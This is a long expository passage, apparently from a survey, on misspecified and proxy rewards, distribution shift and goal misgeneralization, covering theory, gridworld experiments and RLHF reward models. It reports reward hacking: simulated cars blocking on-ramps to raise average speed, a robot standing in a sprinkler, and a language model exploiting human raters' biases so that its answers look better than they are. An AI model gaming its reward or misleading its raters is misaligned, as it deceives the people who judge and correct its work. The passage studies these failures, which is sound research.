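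In a traffic simulation, a small number of autonomous cars drive among human drivers. The true reward is the negative of everyone's total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. In normal human driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. Cars that optimize the proxy block the on-ramps, so that traffic on the highway moves freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so the correlation under human driving did not show that the proxy could fail this way.

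The definition is weaker than visited-state correctness, since the proxy can be wrong in every state the base policy visits as long as the two rewards tend to rise and fall together. Laidlaw and colleagues nevertheless prove a guarantee. Let G be the true reward that a new policy gains over the base policy, and g the proxy reward that it gains, each in units of that reward's standard deviation under the base policy. If the new policy never does anything that the base policy never does, then

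G ≥ (1/r) × [g − √((1 − r²) χ²)],

where χ² compares how often the two policies visit each combination of state and action. For the proof, rescale both rewards so that they have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy. Subtracting r times the true reward from the proxy leaves a remainder with variance 1 − r². The remainder is the part of the proxy that can mislead. Its average is 0 under the base policy, and by the same argument that Tang and colleagues use, a shift of size χ² can raise it to at most √((1 − r²) χ²).

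Suppose r = 0.8 and the new policy gains 0.5 standard deviations of proxy reward. If χ² is 0.25, the true gain is at least (0.5 − 0.6 × 0.5) / 0.8 = 0.25. If the policy gets the same proxy gain by changing behaviour more, so that χ² is 1, the lower bound falls to −0.125, and the policy may have reduced the true reward.

Reward A shows how much the theorem depends on its condition on the new policy. For a base policy that wanders through cells 1 to 5, r is 1 and the penalty disappears, so any policy that stays in those cells gains exactly as much under R* as under A. The theorem does not cover a policy that enters cell 7.

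The formula is a reason to train on the proxy minus a penalty for moving away from the base policy. RLHF usually includes such a penalty, but it compares the policies' actions, not the states they reach. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can give a general guarantee, because small changes in each action can add up. In their glucose simulation, a policy that gives a diabetic patient slightly less insulin each time takes actions similar to the base policy's, but it moves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

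They tested the penalties in five settings: traffic, a pandemic simulation, the glucose simulation, a chatbot, and a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes. The pandemic proxy leaves out the political damage from lockdowns, and the glucose proxy puts the cost of insulin first. The tomato proxy also rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler, where every plant looks watered to it. For the chatbot, a small reward model was the proxy and a larger one stood in for the true reward. Each number in the table is the median true reward of five training runs, and higher is better.

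| Setting | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, KL penalty on actions | Proxy, χ² penalty on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
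| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

KL divergence, another measure of the difference between distributions, penalizes behaviour that is very rare under the base policy less severely than χ² does. This is the only difference between the two penalties in the chatbot case, because the chatbot's answer doesn't affect which prompt comes next.

Without a penalty for moving away from the base policy, every trained policy did worse than the base policy, even though every proxy correlated with the true reward. With the χ² penalty on states and actions, every trained policy did better than the base policy. In traffic and glucose monitoring, training with this penalty achieved about 85% of the improvement that came from training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulation, it achieved 11%, and the best of the other penalties achieved 21%. Staying near the base policy prevented a disaster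 in that simulation, but it also prevented most of the possible improvement.

A designer without the true reward might get worse results than those in the table. The table reports each method's result at the best of several penalty strengths, and choosing that strength requires the true reward, as does calculating r. The chatbot's "true" reward was itself only a model, and the researchers found that a policy could exploit it with enough optimization. The theorem can also be too conservative. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case in which some policy improves both rewards but the formula never gives a positive number.

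### Using a rule in a new domain

All the bounds so far allow an unseen state to have any reward, though people rarely think this way. A spam filter trained on some users' email will probably work for a new user, even though none of the new messages are the same, because users mostly agree on what spam looks like. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives a bound that uses this kind of similarity. The theory covers rules that sort cases into two classes, so it applies to a reward that marks each state as acceptable or unacceptable.

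The designer first chooses a class H of possible rules. For every rule h in H,

deployment error of h ≤ training error of h + Δ + λ.

A rule's error is the share of states it marks wrongly. Δ measures how much the domains differ. It is the largest gap, across all pairs of rules in H, between how often the two rules disagree in training and how often they disagree in deployment. λ is the lowest sum of training and deployment error that any single rule in H can achieve. If λ is large, no rule in H works well in both domains.

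To prove the bound, let h* be the rule that achieves λ. In deployment, h's error rate is at most h*'s error rate plus the rate at which the two rules disagree. That disagreement rate is at most Δ higher in deployment than in training. In training, it is at most the sum of the two rules' error rates. Combining these three inequalities gives the bound.

Suppose the agent in the corridor spent equal time in cells 1 to 5 during training and the designer objects only to cell 7. Let H contain the rules "acceptable up to cell k, unacceptable beyond it" for k from 0 to 8. The rule that accepts every cell has a training error of 0. The rule with k = 6 is right in both domains, so λ is 0. The rules with k = 0 and k = 3 disagree on cells 1 to 3, which make up 60% of training and none of deployment. No other pair gives a larger difference, so Δ is 0.6. The bound on deployment error is therefore 0.6,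 while the true error is 0.25. This bound is loose, but the frequency-ratio bound gives no limit here.

The designer can estimate Δ without judging any deployment states. She collects a sample from each domain and looks for the rules that best tell the samples apart. The estimate needs a margin for chance, which Ben-David and colleagues give as

4 √((2d log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m),

where m is the number of states from each domain, 1 − δ is the level of confidence, and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible H is. For d = 10 and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.57 with 10,000 states from each domain and 0.07 with a million.

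The training record and Δ aren't enough to estimate λ, because λ depends on what the designer wants in deployment. If she objected to cell 6 instead of cell 7, the training record and Δ would be the same, but λ would be 0.25. Ben-David and colleagues expect λ to be small in the cases where people would want to reuse a rule, but this is an assumption about the problem that the training data can't confirm.

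### Which assumptions are enough

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, prove that a method needs both a small Δ and a small λ unless it makes some other assumption or receives labelled examples from deployment. They consider three assumptions: that Δ is small, that λ is small, and that the correct label for any given case is the same in both domains. The first two together are enough, but neither is enough when combined only with the third.

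For rewards, the third assumption, covariate shift, adds nothing to the definitions of correctness. It means only that R* is a fixed function of the state, which those definitions already assume.

A small Δ isn't enough to ensure agreement in deployment. Suppose the states form a long row, in which the odd-numbered states occur in training and are all acceptable, and the even-numbered states occur in deployment. Any stretch of the row contains nearly the same share of the training states as of the deployment states, so Δ is tiny for rules with a single cut-off. One designer may accept all the even-numbered states and another none of them. Both have the same data, so any method gives them the same rule. Its deployment error rates for the two designers add up to 100%, so it is wrong at least half the time for one of them. For the second designer λ is large, but this can't be detected from the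 data.

A small λ isn't enough by itself either. In the corridor, one designer may accept cells 6 and 7 while another rejects both. A rule with a single cut-off fits each designer's intention perfectly, so λ is 0 in both cases, and the agent's record from cells 1 to 5 is the same.

It makes little difference whether the deployment states are absent from training or very rare. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* notes that its examples stay essentially the same if these states have a tiny frequency in training. The frequency ratio C is then finite but enormous, and a training run of ordinary length will probably still miss these states.

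The same paper shows that trying to correct for the shift by giving more weight to the training states that most resemble deployment can help or hurt. Suppose states lie on a line from 0 to 1, and training covers the whole line while deployment covers only the last tenth. In training, states are acceptable up to 0.7, unacceptable from 0.7 to 0.9, and acceptable again after that. The best single cut-off for the whole training set accepts states up to 0.7, so it rejects everything in deployment. Reweighting produces a rule that accepts everything in deployment. This reduces the deployment error from 100% to 0 if those states are in fact acceptable, but raises it from 0 to 100% if they aren't. The designer has the same data in both cases, because the deployment states can lie between the training states and so have no labels.

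*On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, by Ben-David and Urner, shows that even under very strong assumptions about how training and deployment are related, the number of samples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible cases grows. In some settings, though, most of the samples can be unlabelled deployment cases, which are often much cheaper to collect than labelled ones. *Domain adaptation* (2012) proves that a method that must choose its rule from a fixed class may need deployment data, however much training data it has.

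Recent theory also covers shifts in how often conditions occur. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) treats training data as a mixture of normal and crisis periods. For example, if a reward's average error is 0.01 in normal periods and 0.2 in crises, and crises make up 2% of training, the overall training error is about 0.014. If crises make up 20% of deployment, the error there is 0.048. The paper proves a lower bound that matches its upper bound, so a better proof could not remove the penalty for a mismatch between the training and deployment mixtures.

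### What a test without failures shows

Suppose the designer can avoid the problem of shift altogether, by drawing states at random from deployment itself and having someone judge the reward in each. She checks 3,000 and finds no mistakes. If the true rate of mistakes is p and the checks are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting it equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001.

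An evaluator who finds no mistakes in about 3,000 checks can be 95% confident that the mistake rate is no higher than about 0.1%. For other sample sizes, dividing 3 by the number of checks gives nearly the same limit as the exact formula. Over 10 million uses, a rate of 0.1% means 10,000 mistakes. Lowering the limit to one expected mistake in 10 million uses would take about 30 million checks without a failure.

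The true error rate may be much lower than the limit, or zero. But a clean test is also likely if the reward is wrong in one state out of 100,000, because 3,000 checks would have a 97% chance of missing the mistake. In 10 million uses, it would occur about 100 times. That may not matter if each occurrence is a slightly bad answer, but it does if each is a car driving into a crowd.

A shift in frequencies weakens the result further. If the 3,000 states came from training and C is 100, the limit on the error rate in deployment is 10%, or up to a million mistakes in 10 million uses. The same applies if the designer trains the agent further after checking the reward, because C must then also cover whatever the additional training changed.

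Checks that aren't independent provide less evidence than the same number of independent checks. Three thousand consecutive steps from 30 runs of a robot may amount to little more than 30 checks, and if none of the 30 runs fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is still nearly 10% of runs. Tang and colleagues find a similar effect when they estimate a language model's average reward on a scale from 0 to 1. With 1,000 prompts and one answer to each, their formula for the sampling error, excluding the usual penalty term, gives a margin of 0.094 at 95% confidence. Unlimited answers to the same prompts would reduce the margin only to 0.047, and reducing it further would require more prompts.

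## Experiments in simulated environments

A simulated environment removes the main obstacle to checking a reward, because the researchers write the intended reward R* themselves. They can hide R* from the agent, train the agent on a different reward or in a restricted set of situations, and then use R* to score what it does elsewhere. They learn little about how often training fails in real tasks, since they often design the simulated task to cause a failure. Most of these experiments date from 2017 to 2023 and use small networks in grids, mazes and simple video games.

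### A written reward as evidence of what the designer wants

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward and tests it on maps that contain only dirt and grass. In use, the robot comes to a patch of lava, for which Alice never thought to set a penalty. The paper argues that the robot should treat the written reward as evidence about what Alice wants, and only in the environment she wrote it for.

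Their model describes each route by a list of features φ, such as the number of steps on dirt, on grass and on lava. The reward for a route is w·φ, a weighted sum of these features. Alice writes the weights w̃, and her intended weights are w*. To judge what w̃ reveals about w*, first work out how a robot following w̃ would behave on the training map, and let φ̃ be the average features of its routes there. Under the intended weights, that behaviour is worth w*·φ̃. A competent designer usually picks weights that lead to valuable behaviour, so the model assumes that

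P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃),

where a larger β means a better designer. Bayes' rule then turns this around:

P(w* = w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

P(w) is the robot's belief about w before it sees Alice's reward. Z(w) sums exp(β w·φ̃) over all the rewards Alice could have written, which keeps a candidate w from seeming more likely just because it gives every behaviour a high reward.

If the training map has no lava, the robot takes zero steps on lava whatever reward Alice writes. The lava weight then disappears from both w·φ̃ and Z(w), and the robot's belief about lava does not change.

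Suppose the training map offers a route with eight dirt steps and a shorter one with two dirt steps and three grass steps. Alice can write either a reward that sends the robot along the dirt or one that sends it across the grass. She writes the first, which gives −1 per dirt step, −3 per grass step and 0 for lava. The robot considers three candidates for her intended reward, equally likely at the start, and β is 1.

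| Candidate weights (dirt, grass, lava) | Value of dirt route | Value of grass route | Chance Alice would write this reward | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −3, −10 | −8 | −11 | 95% | 49% |
| −1, −3, +10 | −8 | −11 | 95% | 49% |
| −1, −1, 0 | −8 | −5 | 5% | 2% |

Alice's reward is strong evidence that she dislikes grass, but it leaves the first two candidates equally likely. In deployment, the robot can take a shortcut of four dirt steps and one lava step, or a detour of eight dirt steps. A robot that takes Alice's reward literally scores the shortcut at −4 and the detour at −8, so it drives into the lava. A robot that averages over the candidates does the same, because their lava rewards of +10 and −10 cancel. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the robot score each route by the candidate that rates it lowest. The shortcut then scores −14, and the robot takes the detour.

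This robot is cautious about everything new, so it would miss the reward if the lava weight really were +10. The researchers concede that their robot would also avoid a pot of gold. The robot would still avoid lava even if Alice had thought about it and deliberately set its weight to 0 because her robot is fireproof. The 0 made no difference on the training map, so the method ignores it. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), which builds on the same model, points out that the candidates for the intended reward need not come from the set of rewards the designer could have written. The candidates must still include something close to the intended reward.

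To test the method, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues generated training maps with 70% dirt and 30% grass, and test maps with 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They measured how often the robot entered a lava cell. In the simpler versions, the robot observed each cell's terrain directly. In the harder ones, it saw only 50 noisy numbers per cell, and Alice's reward was fitted to examples of dirt, grass and target cells, worth 0.1, −0.2 and 1. The fitted reward also gives lava a value, but that value is arbitrary because none of the examples showed lava.

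Robots using the method entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally, even when nothing in their input identified lava as a separate terrain. In this harder version, every method did worse when Alice first sorted cells into dirt, grass and target and then rewarded the categories. Each lava cell had to be put in one of these categories, and a single cell mistaken for a target is enough to attract the robot. If a map had 20 lava cells and each had a 10% chance of being mistaken for a target, there would be at least one such mistake 88% of the time.

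These results probably overstate somewhat how well the method works, because the researchers first compared several ways of planning on the simpler tasks and kept the best. They also had to approximate Z(w), even on small maps, because computing it exactly requires solving a planning problem for every reward Alice might have written.

Alice's reward led to the right behaviour everywhere she tested it but failed in deployment, like reward A in the corridor. The Lavaland robot plans its route with the reward function, so an arbitrary score for lava can send it onto lava on the first trip.

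In one variation, the robot has two sensors that agree about every cell on the training map. On the test map, one sensor reads some cells as grass while the other reads them as the target. A robot that takes the reward literally may head for these cells, because Alice happened to base the reward on the sensor that misreads them as targets. A robot using the method accounts for the possibility that Alice could equally well have used the other sensor, and goes to a target on which both agree.

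### Rewards that suit one learning algorithm

Designers often choose a reward partly for how fast an agent learns from it. An agent that receives 1 for success and 0 otherwise may wander for a long time before it succeeds, so designers add intermediate rewards and adjust them until training works. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward by trial and error.

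Booth and colleagues tested the consequences in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the agent's true score is the number of steps on which it isn't hungry. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, it can't eat while thirsty, and on each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Four numbers specify a reward function: the rewards for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. The intended reward is (0, 0, 1, 1).

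The researchers trained ten agents on each of 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by the agents' true scores during training. Then they changed one setting of the learning algorithm and ranked the functions again. They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Changing the learning rate, which controls how much each experience alters the agent, gave a tau of 0.11. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 gave 0.07. Over all of training with the reward (−1, −1, −1, 0.1), agents spent between 5,000 and 20,000 steps without hunger at a discount factor of 0.99, and between 87,000 and 102,000 at 0.8.

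The discount-factor result mixes two effects, because changing the discount factor can change both which policy is best under a given reward, as in the three-state shaping example, and how quickly an agent learns. The learning rate doesn't affect which policy is best, so its tau of 0.11 is clearer evidence that a reward can suit one version of an algorithm and not another. Comparisons between four algorithms, using 107 human-written reward functions, gave tau values from −0.08 to 0.25. One of those functions produced a true score of 232,055 with the DDQN algorithm and 107 with A2C.

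Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people with experience in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for this task. They then checked whether the best policy under each final reward was as good as the best policy under the intended reward. This was true for 25 of the 30 rewards when food and water were in adjacent corners, but for only 14 when they were in opposite corners.

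One participant's reward, (−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1), passed in the first layout and failed in the second. In the smaller version of the grid, the food is three steps from the water in the easiest layout and nine in the hardest. An agent that has just drunk has a 73% chance of walking three steps without becoming thirsty, but only a 39% chance of walking nine. On the longer trip, it will probably arrive thirsty and therefore unable to eat. Staying hungry by the water earns a steady 0.5 per step, so under this reward the best policy in the hardest layout is to stay there.

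An agent can experience all four combinations of hunger and thirst in the easiest layout, so no new kind of state caused this failure, and a designer could have checked every number the reward function can produce. The reward was wrong from the start by the test of equal numbers. By the looser test of best policies, it was correct in one layout and incorrect in another, because moving the food changed how the same four numbers added up.

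Many participants never considered how the rewards would add up. In their comments, 83% ranked the four conditions by how good each one was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate over time. One participant gave a reward of 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, which is a sensible middle score, but it made drinking forever the best policy.

According to Booth and colleagues, 15 of the 22 participants in this part of the analysis had also overfitted their reward to an algorithm, but the evidence for this is weaker. They counted a reward as overfitted if another reward the same person had tried did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. They did not compare the two rewards on the algorithm the participant had chosen, so some of these people may simply have submitted a poor reward. The study also covers only one task, in which success is unusually easy to measure.

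### Learned rewards and new agents

A reward learned from comparisons can also depend on the training run that produced it. In the HalfCheetah experiment by McKinney and colleagues, training the first agent for longer produced reward models that were worse at training new agents. The new agents used the same learning algorithm as the first, so the kind of mismatch that Booth and colleagues studied can't explain this result. All the agents started from random behaviour, but the first learned while the reward model was still changing, whereas each new agent learned from the finished model.

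McKinney and colleagues say this matters in practice because someone may want to reuse a learned reward with a more powerful algorithm or a different kind of network. The first agent's success gives little assurance that this will work. According to their summary of earlier work, researchers who had trained language models and Atari agents usually gave the question only a short section of a paper.

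Averaging five reward networks prevented the failures in the two-room environment. A new policy is optimized for the highest score anywhere, so a single large overestimate can divert it. Suppose the errors in 100 unvisited states are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and any error above 2 will divert the policy. With one network, the chance of at least one such error is 90%. Averaging five networks with independent errors reduces the standard deviation to 0.45 and the chance to about 0.04%. Real networks trained on overlapping data tend to share some errors, so the benefit should be smaller.

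The average is less likely to be extremely high in the outside room, though it may still be wrong there. That is enough when the best place to be is inside. McKinney and colleagues warn that the remedies they found may not work at a larger scale. HalfCheetah's true reward is close to a weighted sum of the agent's observations and actions, so a network should have had little trouble representing it.

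A learned reward can fail even if it predicts new comparisons well. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) trained reward models on 52,326 different comparisons in simulated tasks. The models were about as accurate on comparisons held back for testing as on the training comparisons. Policies optimized for the learned rewards nevertheless did very badly under the true reward. The learned rewards consistently scored these policies above policies trained on the true reward, so the poor results came from reward models overrating the behaviour, not from a failure to optimize the learned rewards.

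### The yellow line and the yellow gem

In Lavaland, the robot keeps a list of rewards that Alice might have intended and can act cautiously when those rewards give different values to the same state. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent has no such list. If two features always occur together in training, its policy may depend on either, and researchers have to test the agent where the features occur separately to find out which.

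Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes where it was rewarded for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a random place. They then put it in mazes containing a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting mazes where it had to cross the line to reach the gem. It also occasionally got stuck in a corner. The objects were placed randomly, so the agent could not have been following a habit such as always heading for the top right.

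Suppose one designer wants the agent to collect lines and another wants it to collect yellow things. Both would give the same reward in every training maze, so by the argument about matching runs they would get the same agent. If that agent takes the yellow gem in deployment, the first designer would call it goal misgeneralization and the second would call it a success. The training reward is correct on the visited states for both designers. If the reward also includes a rule for gems and red lines, that rule can match what at most one of them wants in deployment.

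Langosco and colleagues accept this, since they call the result a failure only relative to what the first designer intended. The 89% therefore measures how this network generalized and is not evidence about the quality of the reward. The sampling error is about 6 percentage points either way for new mazes with the same two objects, but the figure might be very different with another colour or shape.

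Their CoinRun agent shows that a single training run can leave two goals in one system. The algorithm trains a policy, which chooses the actions, and a "critic", which estimates how much reward will follow from each state. In training, the coin was always by a wall at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers showed the critic 950 images with and without a coin, the coin made no discernible difference to its estimates, which were much higher near the end of the level. They then made the wall passable. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, but the agent went straight through and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. Reaching the coin, reaching the wall and moving right all fitted the training rewards.

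### When the training rewards could have settled the question

Unlike the reward in the yellow-line maze, the reward in Shah and colleagues' Monster Gridworld could distinguish the two intentions. The agent moves around a 14 × 14 grid with five apples, five shields and five monsters that chase it. An apple earns +1 and a collision with a monster loses 1. A shield earns nothing, but it destroys the next monster that hits the agent. The best policy is to collect shields while there are monsters and apples afterwards.

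The researchers trained some agents on episodes of 25 steps and others on episodes of 100 or 200 steps, then tested them all for 200 steps. They trained ten agents for each length, discarded the best and the worst, and tested the remaining eight on 100 episodes each. Monsters were almost always present in the first 25 steps, but the agents had often destroyed them all later in the episode. When no monsters were left, the agents trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields, and so collected fewer apples. Agents trained for 100 steps had seen grids without monsters, and behaved almost exactly like those trained for 200.

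Here the reward is what the designers intended in every state, so it is correct in all three senses. A person could also have worked out from the training record that only apples are valuable in themselves, because agents sometimes ate apples and received +1 but never received a reward for picking up a shield. But the learning algorithm selects policies that earn a high total reward, and "always prefer shields" earned nearly as much as the intended policy because monsters were almost always present in training, so the two policies rarely differed.

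The failure was also partial, because the agents trained on short episodes collected more shields than those trained on long ones but did not ignore apples. Shah and colleagues place them somewhere in the middle of a range of possible goals, from preferring shields only when there are monsters to always preferring them.

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent that received a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In testing, there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed how many keys it was carrying. The reward for opening a chest was correct throughout, but the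 agent had learned to value collecting keys, which was a step towards opening chests.

In another of Shah and colleagues' environments, the agent never stops learning. It earns +1 for every tree it chops down, and new trees appear more often when more are standing. The chance of a new tree is about 29% per step with nine trees, 9% with one and one in a million with none. At first, the agent earns more as it gets better at chopping. Then it becomes good enough to clear the whole grid, and its reward stays near zero for a long time before it learns to leave some trees standing. When the researchers set the chance of regrowth on an empty grid to zero, the agent still cleared the grid and could never recover. A reward that is correct in every state will eventually correct such an agent only if the environment can recover from the agent's mistakes.

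Shah and colleagues warn that they designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralization, so the examples are weak evidence of how likely it is in practice. They propose taking features that stay fixed in training, changing each one at test time, and counting how many of the changes lead the system to pursue the wrong goal.

### Moving the coin in 2% of levels

The reward in CoinRun was correct wherever the coin was, but during training the coin was always at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues trained further agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Randomizing it in 2% of levels (2,000, if they used their usual 100,000 training levels) greatly improved the agents' behaviour when the coin could be anywhere, and randomizing it in more levels helped further.

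The reward function was the same in all of these runs. Moving some coins added training states in which "get the coin" and "go to the end" earn different rewards. The designers could do this easily because they already knew to vary the coin's position, but a designer who had not thought of it would have had no reason to move the coin.

Agents that ignore the coin sometimes hit it by accident, so the researchers also measured how often an agent would have touched an invisible coin. Even agents trained with the coin always at the end missed a visible coin slightly less often than an invisible one, so they may not have ignored it completely. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and a network with a memory. Their original agent earned almost the same reward whether the coin was visible or not. An agent trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of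 the level learned to collect it wherever it was. They averaged these results over ten training runs, with 1,000 test episodes for each.

A small amount of variation worked less well in another maze, where Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese in the top right-hand corner. As they gradually enlarged the region in which the cheese could appear, the mouse got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but it kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. Nobody has explained why a little variation was enough for Shah and colleagues' CoinRun agents but not for the mouse. The games, networks and algorithms all differed, so 2% is not a general rule for how much variation training needs.

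### Newer mazes

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), a study of choosing training levels deliberately, uses the maze with the cheese again. In most of its training mazes, the cheese sits on a dish, so a shortest path to one is also a shortest path to the other. The intended goal is the cheese, and the researchers never reward the agent for reaching the dish. They encode the dish's position several times in what the agent sees, which encourages it to follow the dish and makes the failure clearer. This helps when testing a remedy, but it makes the maze a poor guide to how often agents would go wrong without such encouragement.

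The same study shows that separating two features isn't always enough to distinguish two goals. If the dish and the cheese are in different places but walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, every policy earns zero under the true goal. The agent's rewards then don't favor seeking cheese over seeking dishes, even though a designer would see that the two are separate.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested the choice between colour and shape with a wider range of objects. They trained agents in 8 × 8 mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Three colours and four shapes gave 12 possible goals. They trained 12 agents on one goal each, and another 96 on one goal followed by a second. None of these 108 agents trained in a maze with more than one object. Each test maze contained two objects,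 some of which had a colour or shape that no agent had encountered before. Every agent faced each of the 276 possible pairs 100 times.

Training had neither required the agents to choose between objects nor rewarded them for preferring one to another, so their choices could have been inconsistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and calculated the chance of each choice from the scores, using the same formula that McKinney and colleagues use for judges' preferences. Under this formula, a difference of 1 means that the agent chooses the higher-scoring object 73% of the time. Brown and Young estimated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. They correctly predicted which object was chosen more often in 90% of the remaining pairs, compared with 50% for guessing, which suggests that the agents' preferences were fairly consistent.

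Shape influenced these preferences more than colour, the reverse of the result with the yellow gem. Brown and Young note that earlier work on image-recognition networks had also found a bias towards shape. Among the individual features, crosses had the strongest influence and black the weakest. The two studies used different objects, networks and amounts of training, so they don't show which of these changed the result. Together they are good evidence against treating the 89% as a general preference for colour. A designer who wanted the agent to prefer lines would have got the wrong preference from one set-up but might have got the right one from another, even though the reward was equally correct in both.

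Agents trained on two goals in sequence still placed some value on features of the first goal after the second stage, even if the second goal did not share them. If the two goals had a feature in common, the agent valued it more strongly and learned less about the new feature that came with it. An agent trained on a red cross and then a red ring could therefore end up with different preferences from one trained on the ring first. Visited-state correctness does not distinguish the two orders, because both use the same goals and the same reward rule. A record of only the final stage's rewards would also omit part of the training that shaped the agent.

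Brown and Young also tried to predict an agent's choices from its training history alone. Their model replaces the network with a few numbers that represent how much the agent values different features. It adjusts these numbers step by step to make reaching the training goal more likely, much as real training adjusts a network. It carries the numbers over from one training stage to the next. They fitted and tested the model on 298 agents, some of which had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze. The model predicted the agents' preferences well, including for kinds of training history not used to fit it. But they first had to observe the behavior of many similar agents in mazes outside their training.

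## Experiments with language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its state is the prompt plus the text so far, and its action is the next token. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) treat the prompt as the state and the whole answer as a single action, a coarser description that is common in this field. The choice of description makes little difference when the model receives one score at the end of its answer.

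A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ answers of 100 tokens. Most are gibberish, but even if only two tokens made sense at each step, there would be about 10³⁰ sensible answers. Training runs score a tiny fraction of these, so nearly every state in deployment is new, as it is for a robot with a camera.

Researchers can't write down R* for a good answer, as they could for mazes. They use substitutes, such as problems with a known solution, a larger model in place of the human judge, or a training set small enough to read by hand.

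### Raters, reward models and automatic checks

Human raters can judge almost any answer they can read and understand, but their scores reflect what convinced them. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) describes a 2024 study of "unintended sophistry", in which a language model trained on human preferences learned to exploit the raters' biases, so that its performance looked better to people than it was. The reward was therefore wrong on visited states, and the researchers could tell only because they had a measure of performance besides the raters' impressions.

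A reward model scores any text immediately, so engineers can use it millions of times. The post *Reward model hacking as a challenge for reward learning* points out that training with a reward model can go wrong even if a perfect source of rewards exists. If that source is too expensive to use throughout training, engineers have to train a reward model on a sample of its judgements. The reward model may be wrong about answers unlike those in the sample, and the policy may learn to produce such answers.

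Automatic checks compare an answer with a key or run a program on a set of tests. They apply the same rule every time, but unit tests cover only particular inputs, so a program can pass every test and still be wrong on other inputs. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) counts rubrics, prompts, thresholds and the method of combining scores as parts of the reward function. Lowering the pass mark from ten tests to nine therefore changes the reward function, even though the tests stay the same.

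### Reward models when the policy drifts

In RLHF, people usually compare answers from a language model that engineers have fine-tuned (trained further) on example answers. Reinforcement learning then changes this model, so its answers differ slightly after the first update.

In 2023, Gao and colleagues introduced an inexpensive way to study what happens as a language model is trained against a learned reward. A large "gold" reward model replaces the human judges, and a smaller reward model learns to imitate it, so researchers can follow both scores throughout training. The typical result is overoptimization, in which the smaller model's score keeps rising while the quality of the answers levels off or falls. Laidlaw and colleagues used a similar setup for their chatbot.

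Ackermann and colleagues prove that more comparisons of the original model's answers may not prevent the reward model from being wrong about the answers that reinforcement learning produces. For example, suppose people prefer longer answers up to 200 words and shorter ones beyond that. The original model nearly always writes between 50 and 150 words, and the reward model can learn only "longer is better" or "shorter is better". It learns "longer is better", which is right for nearly every pair that people compared, and it would learn the same rule from another million such comparisons. Reinforcement learning then pushes the answers past 200 words, where the rule is wrong.

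The example depends on the reward model being too simple to represent what people want. If it could represent their preferences exactly, unlimited comparisons would remove the problem. Ackermann and colleagues assume that real reward models generally can't represent preferences exactly.

Their remedy is to retrain the reward model on the old comparisons, but to give more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to write. If π¹ is the original model and πⁱ the current policy, a comparison between answers a and b to prompt s gets the weight

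w = πⁱ(a | s) πⁱ(b | s) / (π¹(a | s) π¹(b | s)).

Suppose the original model writes more than 200 words 1% of the time and the current policy does so 20% of the time. A pair of long answers then has a weight of about 20 × 20 = 400. But if people compared 10,000 pairs of the original model's answers, only about one pair would contain two long answers. The reward model's scores for long answers would then depend heavily on a single human judgement. Ackermann and colleagues note that such weights make estimates more variable and that the correction doesn't guarantee the best policy. They still report better final policies than standard methods produced on a summarization task and a chatbot task. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) also reports faster training and better results when researchers keep adapting the reward model to the policy's latest answers.

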